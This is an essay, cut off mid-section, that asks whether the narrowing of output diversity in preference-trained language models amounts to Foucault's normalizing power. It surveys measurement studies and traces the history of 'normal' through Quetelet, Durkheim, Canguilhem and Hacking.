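# Sameness in the outputs of preference-trained language models and the idea of normalizing power

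## Preference training, output diversity and the question about norms

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Companies first train such a model on a vast amount of writing, then train it further on judgements about which answers are better. This further training makes the model far more useful, but it also seems to make it repeat itself. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent four current models the request "Write a story" in five slightly different wordings, 1,000 times per wording. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". About half of all 20,000 stories included a lighthouse, though no request mentioned the sea. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* reported similar repetition in 2023, finding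 that 25 jokes made up about 90% of those ChatGPT told.

Some critics think the problem goes beyond dull stories. They draw on the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, who used the term "normalizing power" for power that compares people with a norm, ranks their differences from it and works to bring them closer. They also use the work of Georges Canguilhem, a physician and philosopher who wrote about what doctors mean by "normal", and Ian Hacking, a philosopher who studied how statistics came to classify people. Engineers measure a drop in the variety of a model's output. The question here is whether that drop is an instance of normalizing power, and answering it requires some background on both the engineering and the philosophy.

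### A model as a distribution over texts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the standard definition of a language model as a probability distribution over texts. Text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens. To produce an answer, software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

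A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers can learn almost nothing from a single answer about how varied its outputs are. They have to send the prompt many times and look at how much the answers differ.

The element of chance does not guarantee varied answers. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six commercial systems for six random numbers between 1 and 49, 200 times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same six numbers in 101 of its 200 answers and produced only eight different sets. With fair draws, the chance of even one repeated set among 200 is about one in 700. Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells measurements of AI answers, did not rule out that the providers' servers were returning stored replies to repeated prompts, which would produce the same pattern. Lottery numbers still have an advantage over stories as a test,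 because their unbiased spread is known, while nobody knows how many stories in a thousand ought to have a lighthouse.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training is the collective name for everything that turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant. Lambert illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with what looks like stray text from web pages, including a passage on the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built from Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops.

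The classic recipe for preference training dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000, mostly written by people. SFT teaches the model the question-and-answer format, but because it only provides answers to copy, it does not teach it that one acceptable answer is better than another.

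For preference training, engineers collect preference pairs. The model produces two answers to one prompt, and a rater marks the better one. The judgement is relative, and Lambert points out that the preferred answer may well be wrong, so long as the other is worse.

Developers then use a set of such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts these scores so that the gap between two of them predicts which answer raters choose. Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a gap of one point means a chance of about 73% that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. If 60 raters in 100 prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B, a well-fitted reward model gives A a slightly higher score. The disagreement of the 40 is recorded only as a smaller gap, and a reader can't tell from it whether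 they were careless or had a different taste.

In the last step the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a change of target, from reproducing the distribution of the training text, as a base model does, to shifting that distribution toward text that evaluators rate highly.

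The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so a model trained against it for too long can produce repetitive or nonsensical text that still scores well. To limit this, engineers subtract a KL penalty (named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's distribution moves away from its starting point, usually the model as it stood after SFT. A larger penalty weight, β, keeps the model closer to that starting point, even when moving away would raise the reward. In its usual form, the penalty is heavy for producing text that the starting model gave low probability, but light for abandoning text that it gave high probability. This asymmetry, expressed mathematically, is part of the case for treating lost variety as a side effect of training.

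Training methods have multiplied since 2022. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. AI models now often replace human raters, in proportions that the leading companies do not publish. Many models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, which does not use anyone's preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that this stage has no KL penalty in Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. So "preference training", which covers RLHF and DPO, is one part of post-training, and a loss of variety in a finished assistant could have come from another part.

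### Narrowing and convergence

People who complain that "AI all sounds the same" may mean either of two things. Narrowing is the loss of variety in one model's outputs compared with those of its base model; engineers often call it mode collapse or diversity collapse. Convergence is the similarity of answers from different models to the same prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, reports both, as repetition within a model and homogeneity between models.

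Hamilton and Mimno's stories show the difference. The table compares how often each word occurs, per million words, in the generated stories and in a collection of contemporary English-language novels.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
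| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

Google's model has a favourite name, and so do OpenAI's and the Allen Institute's, but the names differ. The lighthouse turns up everywhere. In other words, the models are repetitive about names without agreeing on them, and they do agree on the setting. (Strictly speaking, the table does not demonstrate narrowing, because Hamilton and Mimno sampled only finished assistants and had no base models to set beside them.)

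Repetition within one model and similarity across models can occur separately. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 one-word requests to 105 models, eight times each. Asked for a cheese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times, so it was completely repetitive but differed from most of the other models. Conversely, if ten models each spread their answers over the same thirty cheeses, each would be varied, but a user who switched from one to another would notice no difference.

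Across all models, "oak" accounts for 95% of the answers to "Name a tree", and "serendipity" for 46% of the answers to "Pick a word", but these pooled shares mix the spread within each model with the spread between models. Parikh therefore gave each model a single vote, its most frequent answer, for part of the analysis. Someone who uses one assistant gets its narrowed range of answers, and consulting a second assistant widens that range only if the two have not converged.

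### How researchers measure variety

Long answers rarely match word for word, so most studies compare meanings with sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. A diversity score for a prompt is 1 minus the similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that this score fell from 0.32 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.12 and 0.11 for the two assistants made from it. This is narrowing in the strict sense because the base model and the assistants come from the same family.

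Findings about diversity can depend on how it is measured. On a story-writing task, one of the two assistants scored much higher than the base model for variety of wording (0.80 against 0.23), but its stories were more alike by embedding distance, which fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Embedding distance can also mislead, because two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format and will look similar even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) focus on how much of the reported sameness this explains.

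Where answers fall into distinct kinds, such as names or trees, researchers can count the different answers instead. A plain count is misleading because it gives an answer that came up once the same weight as one that came up 900 times. The effective number of answers corrects for this. It is the number of equally common answers that would be as varied as the actual mix. Schaeffer and colleagues use the usual formula, the exponential of the Shannon entropy.

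A model might give three answers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Multiplying each share by its natural logarithm and dropping the minus sign gives 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, which add up to an entropy of 1.03. The effective number of answers is e raised to the power 1.03, or about 2.8, so the mix is nearly as varied as three equally common answers. If the shares were 98%, 1% and 1%, the effective number would be 1.1, although a plain count would still give three.

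Some authors use a related formula, based on the chance that two randomly drawn answers match. In the example that chance is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Its inverse, 2.6, is also an effective number, but slightly smaller because it gives more weight to common answers. Żatuchin reports the inverse. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, report the chance itself. In stories from 20 models, two characters drawn at random from one model's output shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, as they would with a pool of about 14 equally common names. Figures from the two formulas are not directly comparable.

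Any effective number also leaves out how the answers are distributed. Two answers at 50% each give 2.0, and one answer at 80% with four others at 5% each gives 2.2, but these cases are very different for anyone trying to get a different answer from the model. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read the effective number together with the share of the top answer.

The Vendi Score applies the idea to embeddings, so nobody has to decide by hand which answers count as the same. For 16 answers, it ranges from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated). In the Olmo 3 comparison, it fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

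These numbers mean little without a comparison, either with the base model or with people. On 14 categories with full human data, Parikh found an effective number of 2.2 answers across models, with one vote per model, and 8.9 across people. The comparison with people is rough because the models were asked for one word, while the people, American undergraduates around 2004, listed as many examples as they could and Parikh counted only the first.

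### Two senses of "norm"

In statistics, the usual value can be the mean, the median or the mode. If five answers are 100, 100, 120, 200 and 480 words long, the mean (the total divided by five) is 200 words, the median (the middle value) is 120, and the mode (the most frequent value) is 100. Names of trees and characters have no mean or median, so in studies of such answers "the usual one" has to be the mode.

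A mode is always relative to a particular population. "Serendipity" is the modal word among Parikh's 105 models, but it ranks 113th in ordinary-text frequency among the 122 words they produced. A model's output can be typical of other models and still be eccentric by the standard of human writing, as the lighthouse keepers are.

A statistical norm, such as a mean, median or mode, describes what is usual in a population. A prescriptive norm is a standard for how things ought to be. The word "normal" has long been used for both, but the two can differ. On many roads, for example, the usual speed is above the legal limit.

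Preference training connects the norm as a standard with the norm as what is usual. A rater who marks one answer as better is judging what an answer ought to be like, and training on thousands of these judgements makes the model usually give the kind of answer that raters approved of.

Those who see the narrowing as normalization build on that connection. In their view, raters and the companies that instruct them set a standard, the reward model ranks answers by it, and training moves outputs toward the highest-ranked answers. The opposing view treats the narrowing as a by-product of the training objective and of ordinary human habits such as typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text when answers are otherwise equally good. Several factual disputes bear on which view is right. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the best-known evidence for sameness across models does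 not establish it. Parikh finds that in open models the largest step toward the common answers comes with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data is used, whereas other researchers attribute the narrowing to the preference stage. It is also unclear whether models drift toward the average of human writing or toward an ideal that few people write. Since normalizing power, as Foucault meant it, acts on people, the case for normalization depends heavily on whether the narrowing extends to those who use the models.

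## How "normal" came to mean both usual and right

The Latin word *norma* meant a carpenter's square, and "normal" was at first a geometry term for a line at right angles to another. Literary Hub's *How, Exactly, Did We Come Up with What Counts As 'Normal'?* points out that even in geometry the word could both describe and praise. Whether a line is perpendicular is a matter of fact, but mathematicians have also admired the right angle as a kind of perfection.

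The word "normal" took on its modern sense in medicine. Cryle, in *Normal*, finds it in writing about health from the start of the nineteenth century, and Hacking (1990), in *The Taming of Chance*, dates its most common present meaning to the 1820s. Doctors called an organ normal when it worked as a healthy organ does. Over the following decades, statisticians and sociologists developed ideas about the average that later writers attached to the word. The doctors had left them the problem of how to tell which state is normal.

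### Disease as a difference of degree

For most of medicine's history, doctors saw disease as different in kind from health. Canguilhem's *The Normal and the Pathological* (1943, with additions in 1966) describes two versions of this belief. In one, disease is something that enters the body, such as a worm, a demon or a germ. In the other, which goes back to the Hippocratic writers of ancient Greece, disease is both a disturbance of the whole body's balance and the body's effort to recover it.

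The French physician François Broussais put health and disease on a single scale. In *On Irritation and Madness* (1828), he argued that all diseases consist of too much or too little excitation in the tissues, compared with the normal degree. He held that the stimulants that keep people healthy also make them ill when their intensity changes. A doctor who knows how a healthy organ works could therefore, in principle, explain every way it goes wrong.

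Auguste Comte, the founder of positivism (the doctrine that knowledge consists of laws connecting observable facts), took up Broussais's theory the same year and made it a general principle. In the fortieth lecture of his *Course of Positive Philosophy*, he wrote that illness only carries ordinary phenomena beyond the upper or lower limit of their normal variation and never produces really new ones.

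Comte liked the principle partly because it gave biologists a substitute for experiments. A chemist can change one condition and watch what follows, but the parts of an organism depend on one another, so a drastic intervention upsets all of them or kills the animal. Diseases change the body more gradually, and a patient's recovery serves as a check. Canguilhem thought that Comte also had a political motive. If a society in crisis is like a sick body, which still follows the laws of the healthy one, then the cure is to bring society back to its permanent structure.

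Comte's account depends on knowing the limits of normal variation, but Canguilhem objected that Comte never gives a criterion for them. Comte insists that scientists must establish the normal state before they study disease, yet he uses "normal", "natural" and "physiological" interchangeably. When he tries to define the limits, he appeals to a "harmony" between influences inside and outside the organism, a concept Canguilhem called "more aesthetic and moral than scientific". Comte also gives no medical examples, and it is hard to see how a hardened artery differs from a healthy one only in having more or less of something.

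### Quetelet's average man

Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer, seemed to have the missing criterion. Astronomers who measure a star's position many times get slightly different results. Small errors are more common than large ones, so the results form a bell-shaped curve. Because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, the average is the best estimate of the star's true position.

From the 1830s on, Quetelet applied this reasoning to human beings. In his *Letters on probability* (1846), he noticed that the chest measurements of more than 5,000 Scottish soldiers varied much as they would if a clumsy person had measured one soldier over and over. He concluded that the soldiers shared a single underlying type, with a chest of about 40 inches, and that individuals missed it by varying amounts.

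Astronomers' measurements of a star vary around its one true position, but soldiers' chest measurements vary mainly because the soldiers differ in size. Quetelet took the mean, which had been a way to estimate a real quantity, and treated it as a real quantity itself, a step Hacking regards as crucial. The bell curve does not justify that step, because such a curve appears whenever many small, independent influences add up, whether or not there is a true value for them to disturb.

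Quetelet at first called the average man a fiction. Jahoda (2015), in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences*, describes how Quetelet later treated the average man as the genuine type of a nation, a race or humanity. Constant causes produced the type, and "accidental causes", which cancel out in large numbers, produced the differences between individuals. On this view, a person who differs from the average is an error. Quetelet also held that the average man was the best of people, the most beautiful and moral, and as intelligent as his era allowed.

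In the interview *Life on the Bell Curve* (Fleming and Porter, 2004), the historian Theodore Porter suggests why this seemed plausible. Quetelet had lived through the Belgian Revolution of 1830, which threatened his scientific plans, and he admired the average for its stability. Individuals swing between radicalism and conservatism, or fall desperately in love, while averages barely move. He also borrowed Aristotle's idea that virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. This idea suits traits for which both extremes are bad, but it suits intelligence much less well, since few people think having too much of it is a vice.

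Quetelet admired the average body, but he wanted legislators to lower the average rate of crime. Court records showed nearly the same number of crimes each year, and he thought one could forecast the number of murderers and forgers almost as one forecasts births and deaths. He concluded that the causes of crime lay in a country's laws, schools and economy, and that the criminal merely carried out what society had prepared. A government could change those conditions and see whether the figures fell.

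### Galton on mediocrity, Durkheim on social health

Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics", used Quetelet's curve but did not admire the average. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he ranked people by natural ability, on a scale from "idiots and imbeciles" to genius. Only the low extreme was bad, and the average was merely mediocre. Galton wanted people he judged gifted to have more children and people he judged inferior to have fewer, which he hoped would move the population up the scale.

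Galton's own research suggested that this would be difficult. Very tall parents tend to have tall children, but the children are on average less exceptional than the parents. In 1886 he called this "regression towards mediocrity". He took it to mean that breeding from the top of the curve would never produce a lasting change. He looked instead to what biologists then called "sports", individuals who depart abruptly from their type and start a new type with its own average.

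Galton had some respect for averages. He made composite photographs by exposing several faces briefly on one plate, and he thought the blended face usually looked better than the originals because individual blemishes disappeared. Porter explains that Galton blended faces only within groups he considered natural types, such as Irishmen or murderers. Galton could therefore praise the average of a type and still believe some types were worth more than others. Quetelet and Galton drew the same curve but disagreed about which part of it was best, so their judgments must have come from something other than the curve.

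Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, wanted to tell good social conditions from bad ones without relying on the sociologist's own preferences. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he reasoned by analogy with medicine. Everyone agrees that health is good, so if health has an outward sign, a scientist can look for it. Durkheim proposed that this sign is generality. He called a practice normal for a type of society, at a given stage of its development, if it occurs in the average society of that type at that stage.

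Durkheim concluded that crime is normal, because every known society has some. A particular crime rate may still be pathological if it is far above what is usual for societies of the same type. Unlike Quetelet, he used the average of societies rather than of individuals. The average society has a fairly steady number of suicides every year, even though the average person does not commit suicide.

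Durkheim saw that being general was not enough to make a practice normal. A custom can survive from habit long after the conditions that made it useful have gone, so he asked sociologists to confirm that a general practice still fits the way the society lives. He trusted generality in the first place for a biological reason, which was that the most widespread forms of life could hardly have survived, he thought, if they were not on the whole the most advantageous.

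Hacking opens *As real as cosmic forces*, his chapter on Durkheim, with a passage from Durkheim's first study of suicide. Durkheim admits that nobody can measure exactly how happy a society is, and proposes instead to compare how healthy societies are, using the suicide rate as an indicator of their malaise. In the *Rules* he likewise says that politicians should act like doctors, preventing illness where they can and otherwise trying to cure it, rather than drive a society towards an ideal that attracts them.

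### Why an average cannot supply a norm

Canguilhem defended *The Normal and the Pathological* as a medical thesis in 1943, while he was active in the French Resistance. In it he mainly criticized the physiologist Claude Bernard's version of the theory of Broussais and Comte. Bernard, unlike Comte, had experimental evidence. He showed that an animal's body makes its own sugar, that healthy blood always contains some, and that sugar passes into the urine when its level in the blood rises above a threshold. A diabetic therefore seems to differ from a healthy person only in the amount of sugar in the blood.

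Canguilhem accepted the measurements but denied that they could establish on their own what counts as disease. A laboratory can report that one blood sample contains less calcium than another. But to call the level too low, someone has to know what low calcium does to patients, and doctors learn that in hospitals from people who have convulsions. Bernard mixed measurement with judgment in his own definitions of disease. He sometimes described it as a quantitative variation in normal phenomena and sometimes as their "disproportion" or "discordance", words that already imply that something is wrong.

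An average of many measurements summarises a group, and a person who differs from it may be ill, well or simply unusual. Canguilhem repeats Bernard's story of a physiologist who collected urine at a railway station used by people of many nations so that he could analyse average European urine. The mixture he analysed didn't match any one person's urine. Canguilhem also cites Napoleon, whose pulse was reportedly 40 beats a minute, when the usual figure is about 70. If a person's heart meets every demand on it at 40 beats a minute, that rate is normal for that person. In a later essay, also called *The Normal and the Pathological*, Canguilhem follows the neurologist Kurt Goldstein in saying that doctors should compare patients with themselves, at different times or in different situations.

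The essay also discusses the belief that individuals are imperfect copies of a type. Bernard held that nature has an ideal type for everything but never realises it. Canguilhem replied that if truth lies in a type that does not exist, science can never grasp what exists. He proposed seeing each individual as an attempt at living, whose success or failure depends on what becomes of it. His reply, though aimed at Bernard, applies equally to Quetelet's view of deviation as error.

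Canguilhem also argued from evolution. The first members of a new species must differ from the average of the old one. If every such difference were pathological, a healthy new species would be descended from sick animals. He therefore distinguished an anomaly, which is only a difference, from a pathology, which is a difference that makes life worse in particular surroundings. His teaching notes, translated in the anthology *A Vital Rationalist* (2000), mention wingless fruit flies. The biologists Philippe L'Héritier and Georges Teissier found that these flies, which look defective, did better than winged flies in a draughty environment.

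### Frequent because normal

Canguilhem argued that most individuals may have a trait because it is normal, by which he meant that it works well in the conditions they live in. People tend to assume the reverse, that a trait is normal because most individuals have it.

He illustrated this with a species of butterfly that has a grey form and a black form. The black ones are more vigorous, and in captivity they eliminate the grey ones. In the wild, birds could easily see black wings against tree bark, so grey was more common. Then, in industrial districts of England and Germany, the number of birds fell and black became common. (Biologists now put more weight on soot, which darkened the trees and hid the black insects, but the argument is the same.) Counting the insects before and after would have given two different statistical norms, which would have shown which form was doing better but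 not why.

Humans largely create the conditions they live in. Canguilhem, drawing on the sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, pointed out that average lifespan depends on hygiene, working conditions and medical care. It partly reflects how much a society is willing to do to keep its members alive, so it would be odd to treat it as a biological fact about how long people ought to live.

Canguilhem gives a still clearer example in his notes on child psychology. The psychologist Jean Piaget compared children's thinking with that of a rational, scientifically minded adult. If a survey found that most adults do think this way, Canguilhem argues, the reason would be compulsory schooling, which had trained several generations to meet that standard. Schooling would have moved the average towards a standard that people had already set.

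What is common is not always healthy. Where most people carry malaria parasites, infection is usual but still an illness. Canguilhem himself noted that domestic animals often have anomalies that would have killed them in the wild, and that they survive because people shelter them. A trait may be frequent because it meets a norm or for a different reason, and nobody can tell which from its frequency.

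### Health as the capacity to set norms

If the average does not separate health from illness, something else must, and Canguilhem looked for it by starting with living things rather than with doctors. No organism is indifferent to its conditions. It absorbs some substances and expels others, its blood clots, and its wounds heal. He took these reactions as a sign that life itself prefers some states to others, before anyone thinks about it. He called this capacity normativity. Philosophers ordinarily call a judgement normative when it measures something against a norm, but Canguilhem reserved the fullest sense of the word for establishing norms.

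A sick organism has norms too. Goldstein observed that the soldiers he treated for brain injuries kept their surroundings in strict order and avoided any task that might overwhelm them. Their lives could be stable, but only inside what he called a "shrunken" environment. Canguilhem made this his general model of illness, in which the sick live by a norm that works only as long as little changes. He also gives the everyday example of a person with low blood pressure who lives comfortably at low altitude but could not tolerate the mountains if they ever had to live there.

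Healthy people can live by several norms and establish a new one when their circumstances change. Canguilhem called them "more than normal" and described health as "the luxury of being able to fall ill and recover". It follows that someone perfectly adapted to a single way of life may be less healthy than he looks, and that recovery settles the body into a new order rather than returning it to its earlier state.

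Canguilhem extended the argument to the mind. Psychologists who call a patient badly adapted usually have a particular way of life in mind, often their own, and have forgotten that they got it from history and upbringing. He even suggested that an abnormal mind may be abnormal because it obeys its norms too well.

One criticism of Canguilhem is that he makes health a matter of opinion. Moya-Diez and Vagelli (2022), in *Georges Canguilhem on Sex Determination and the Normativity of Life*, count the philosopher Christopher Boorse among those who have read him this way. Boorse's theory defines health by whether the parts of the body function at a level that is statistically typical for the species. Moya-Diez and Vagelli reply that the preferences Canguilhem had in mind belong to organisms, and even to cells, and come before any conscious judgement. Their reading clears him of subjectivism, but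 it requires accepting that a cell can value something, which many biologists would call a metaphor.

Canguilhem's case against the average holds even if one rejects his account of cells. Boorse cannot begin with statistics either, because he has to say what a function is before he can ask what level of functioning is typical. He defines function in terms of survival and reproduction.

In the 1966 additions, Canguilhem wrote that he did not think societies have norms in the way organisms do. A lizard's needs show in how it lives in its habitat, and nothing within the lizard opposes them. But a single person can challenge a society's rules, which is enough to show that the rules do not belong to the society as a whole.

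Canguilhem returned to the carpenter's square. A norm is something people use to straighten what they find crooked or, in the words that the disability studies entry *Normal* uses as its epigraph, "to impose a requirement on an existence". People make such a rule when something already strikes them as out of line, so in practice they notice the abnormal before they define the normal, although a dictionary has to define the normal first. Foucault, Canguilhem's student and friend, took up this idea of the norm as a demand.

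### Hacking's two ideals

Canguilhem asked whether an average can justify a norm, and Hacking asked how so many people came to feel that it does. Hacking begins with what he calls an avalanche of printed numbers. Between about 1820 and 1840, European governments published more and more tables of crimes, illnesses and suicides, and readers found regularities in them that nobody could have seen before. In *The argument*, the opening chapter, Hacking writes that human nature had been the central concept of Enlightenment psychology, and that by the end of the nineteenth century "normal people" was replacing it. Everyone was supposed to share human nature, but people can be more or less normal, so anyone using the newer concept can also sort people by it.

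Hacking observes that a speaker can use "normal" to state a fact and a value at once. A doctor who tells parents that their child's weight is not normal is comparing the child with other children. The parents will also understand that something is wrong and that they should act, though the doctor has given no argument for that. If the doctor had said "unusual", they might have asked whether it mattered.

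Hacking finds another ambiguity in Comte. In medicine, a patient's normal state is the one the patient used to be in and wants back. Comte applied this idea to society, but he also believed in progress, so for him the normal could be a perfection nobody had reached yet. Hacking considers this tension "an even richer source of hidden power" than the ambiguity between fact and value.

He sees the two sides of it in Durkheim and Galton. For Durkheim the normal is the healthy state, which a society should try to restore if it has left it, so his followers worry about departures in either direction. For Galton the normal is only the average, which people should try to surpass, so his followers want the entire curve to move and regard staying near the middle as failure. People easily move from one ideal to the other. For example, a minister may promise to bring weak schools up to normal standards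 and, once they get there, complain that normal standards are too low.

Galton also changed what statisticians thought an average was. Quetelet had explained the bell curve as the result of many small causes disturbing a hidden type. *Les recherches de Ian Hacking sur l'histoire des usages des probabilités* (Desrosières, 2006) describes how, in Hacking's history, statistical characteristics came to count as explanations in themselves. Hacking traces this change to Galton's work on inheritance, which used the properties of the curve to explain why exceptional families tend to produce less exceptional children. After that, people could attach importance to the average without believing in Quetelet's average man.

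People, unlike atoms, also react to statistics about themselves. "Few of us fancy being pathological," Hacking writes, so most of us try to be normal, and by trying we change what is normal. This explanation of why normal traits are common differs from Canguilhem's, in which black butterflies became common because their colour helped them survive. In Hacking's account, people learn what the norm is and adjust to it, and may do so even when it does them no good.

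### A later and less even history

Hacking's evidence comes mainly from what scientists, doctors and officials wrote, so it doesn't show how far the idea of the normal had spread beyond specialists. The blog post *Ian Hacking on chance as worldview* quotes his regret at having said "too little about institutions, and too much about sentences".

Peter Cryle and Elizabeth Stephens think the word "normal" spread slowly. In *Normality* (2017) they follow it through a series of historical cases, and Stephens summarises their findings in *#notnormal* (2019). Until the very end of the nineteenth century, "normal" was a specialist term that people used only in professional settings, and it did not enter everyday speech until the middle of the twentieth.

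When Quetelet held up the average man as an ideal, the bell curve was not yet called the "normal" curve. Desrosières credits that name to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1894, though Galton had already written of "normal variability" in 1889. For much of the nineteenth century, doctors discussed normal and pathological states while statisticians discussed averages, types and errors. The two discussions influenced each other, but a historian who describes them all as theories of "the normal" is partly applying a later vocabulary to them.

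Cryle and Stephens also argue that the normal is a system with inconsistent meanings, not a single standard that forces people to conform. They say it tends to become prominent when people are arguing about it. Stephens gives the example of the 2016 American presidential election. For twenty years, scholars in several fields had criticised norms as harmful to the people they were imposed on. Yet progressive commentators began to attack Donald Trump as "not normal" and to defend the normal as precious and under threat.

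Porter gives an example from around 1950, when the word "normal" was becoming popular. The Kinsey reports on sexual behaviour put the proportion of homosexuals in the American population at 10%. Porter considers this figure very high, because the definition was broad and perhaps because of the kind of people who were willing to give such interviews. Gay organisations nevertheless kept using it as evidence that homosexuality is normal, even though it is not the sexuality of the majority. Porter agrees with Foucault and Hacking that statistics can be used to control people who differ from the usual, but adds that people can use the same figures to argue that a difference is an ordinary part of human variation.

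These findings make it unlikely that ordinary people in the nineteenth century worried about whether they were normal, or at least that they used that word for the worry. They also suggest that the history of the idea from Broussais to the present was not a simple progression. If "normal people" had begun to replace "human nature" by 1900, it had probably done so among scientists and officials but not yet among the general public.

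Hacking's boldest claim, that "normal" was one of the most powerful ideological tools of the twentieth century, holds up better, because that is when Cryle and Stephens find the word entering common speech. Its late arrival doesn't affect Canguilhem's argument, which is about whether an average can justify a norm. It may also help explain why the two meanings are so hard to separate. By the time most people learned the word, doctors had long used it for health and statisticians had applied it to the middle of a curve, so the public learned both senses together.

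## What Foucault meant by normalizing power

For Canguilhem, a norm was a demand that people make on whatever seems irregular to them. In *Discipline and Punish* (1977), a history of the prison first published in French in 1975, Foucault asked how people enforce such demands. He examined the routines of schools, barracks and workshops, mostly in the eighteenth century, and called the close training of individual bodies and habits there "discipline". In his account, its instruments were simple: superiors watched their subordinates, judged them against a norm, and did both at once in examinations. He called the judging "normalizing judgment".

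### Penalties for falling short

Courts punish acts that a law forbids, but teachers, officers and foremen punished much that no law mentioned, such as lateness, idle chatter, bad posture and lack of cleanliness. In 1809, one workshop required workers to greet each other on arrival and docked half a day from anyone who was absent for more than five minutes without warning the employer.

Armies and schools also punished people for not being good enough. Prussian infantry regulations ordered "the greatest severity" for a soldier who had not learned to handle his rifle correctly. A pupil who had forgotten yesterday's catechism had to learn it and repeat it the next day without a mistake. The sergeant and the teacher wanted to know how far each person still was from the required standard, whereas a judge decides whether the accused broke the law.

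Foucault noticed that the standard in such places was partly set by regulation and partly based on an observed regularity, such as the time it takes to learn a trade. The Christian Schools, run by a Catholic teaching order, did not give children lessons that were beyond them, but they also fixed the length of each stage. A pupil who could not move up after three examinations had to sit in full view on the bench of the "ignorant".

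The typical penalty was more practice. "To punish is to exercise," Foucault writes, meaning that teachers relied on the extra copying to correct the fault, whether or not the pupil felt sorry. Rewards mattered at least as much. The Christian Schools used a points system in which a child who owed a penance worth six points could hand in a privilege worth ten and get four points back. Foucault argues that teachers who kept such accounts had moved from judging single acts to judging the children themselves and what each was worth.

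His fullest example is the École Militaire, the royal military school in Paris, whose records from the 1750s and 1760s describe a system of "honorary" classes. Boys in the "very good" class wore a silver epaulette and received the same punishments as soldiers. The "good" wore red silk and silver, and the staff could also put them in a cage or make them kneel. The "mediocre" wore red wool, and the "bad" wore brown wool and risked solitary confinement in a dark dungeon. For a time, a "shameful" class lived apart and dressed in sackcloth. Boys moved up and down according to frequent reports on their conduct, regardless of age. The staff wanted the shameful class to end up with no members. A boy who behaved well got his uniform back and rejoined another class, but he still ate and spent his free time with the shameful until the staff were sure of his conduct.

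### Five operations

From cases like this Foucault drew a list of five operations, which together make up what he means by "normalizes".

| Operation | What the people in charge do | At the École Militaire |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Set each person's conduct beside that of the whole group | Officers and teachers report on all the boys at short intervals |
| Differentiating | Tell individuals apart by where they stand in relation to a rule | Each boy belongs to a class |
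| Ranking | Measure abilities and attach a value to the measurements | Silver outranks brown wool |
| Homogenizing | Press everyone to conform to one model | Every boy must show the same obedience and attention to his studies |
| Excluding | Mark the outer limit of acceptable difference | The shameful live apart in sackcloth |

Foucault says that the rule may be a minimum to reach, an average to respect or an optimum to approach. In a modern school, these would be the pass mark, the class average and full marks, and a teacher can use any of them to tell a pupil to do better. So the norm in *Discipline and Punish* may be a statistical average but does not have to be.

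Foucault thought normalizing power was distinctive because it makes people more alike while also differentiating them. It "imposes homogeneity; but it individualizes", because it lets people measure the gaps between individuals. A teacher can say that one pupil is twelve marks behind another only if both have sat the same examination. The École pressed every boy toward a single pattern of good conduct, and its staff thereby learned a good deal about how each boy differed from it. They used this knowledge to decide what each would be fit for when he left.

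Foucault connects this with the decline of inherited rank. He thought degrees of normality increasingly replaced the old marks of status, or at least supplemented them. When people are formally equal and no longer sorted by birth, they can still be sorted partly by how normal they are, and this sorting looks like mere measurement.

### The smallpox lecture

By 1978 Foucault was tired of the word "normalization." In a lecture on 25 January, published in *Security, Territory, Population*, he asked, "What is not normalization? I normalize, you normalize, and so on." He then separated two procedures that his earlier work had not distinguished.

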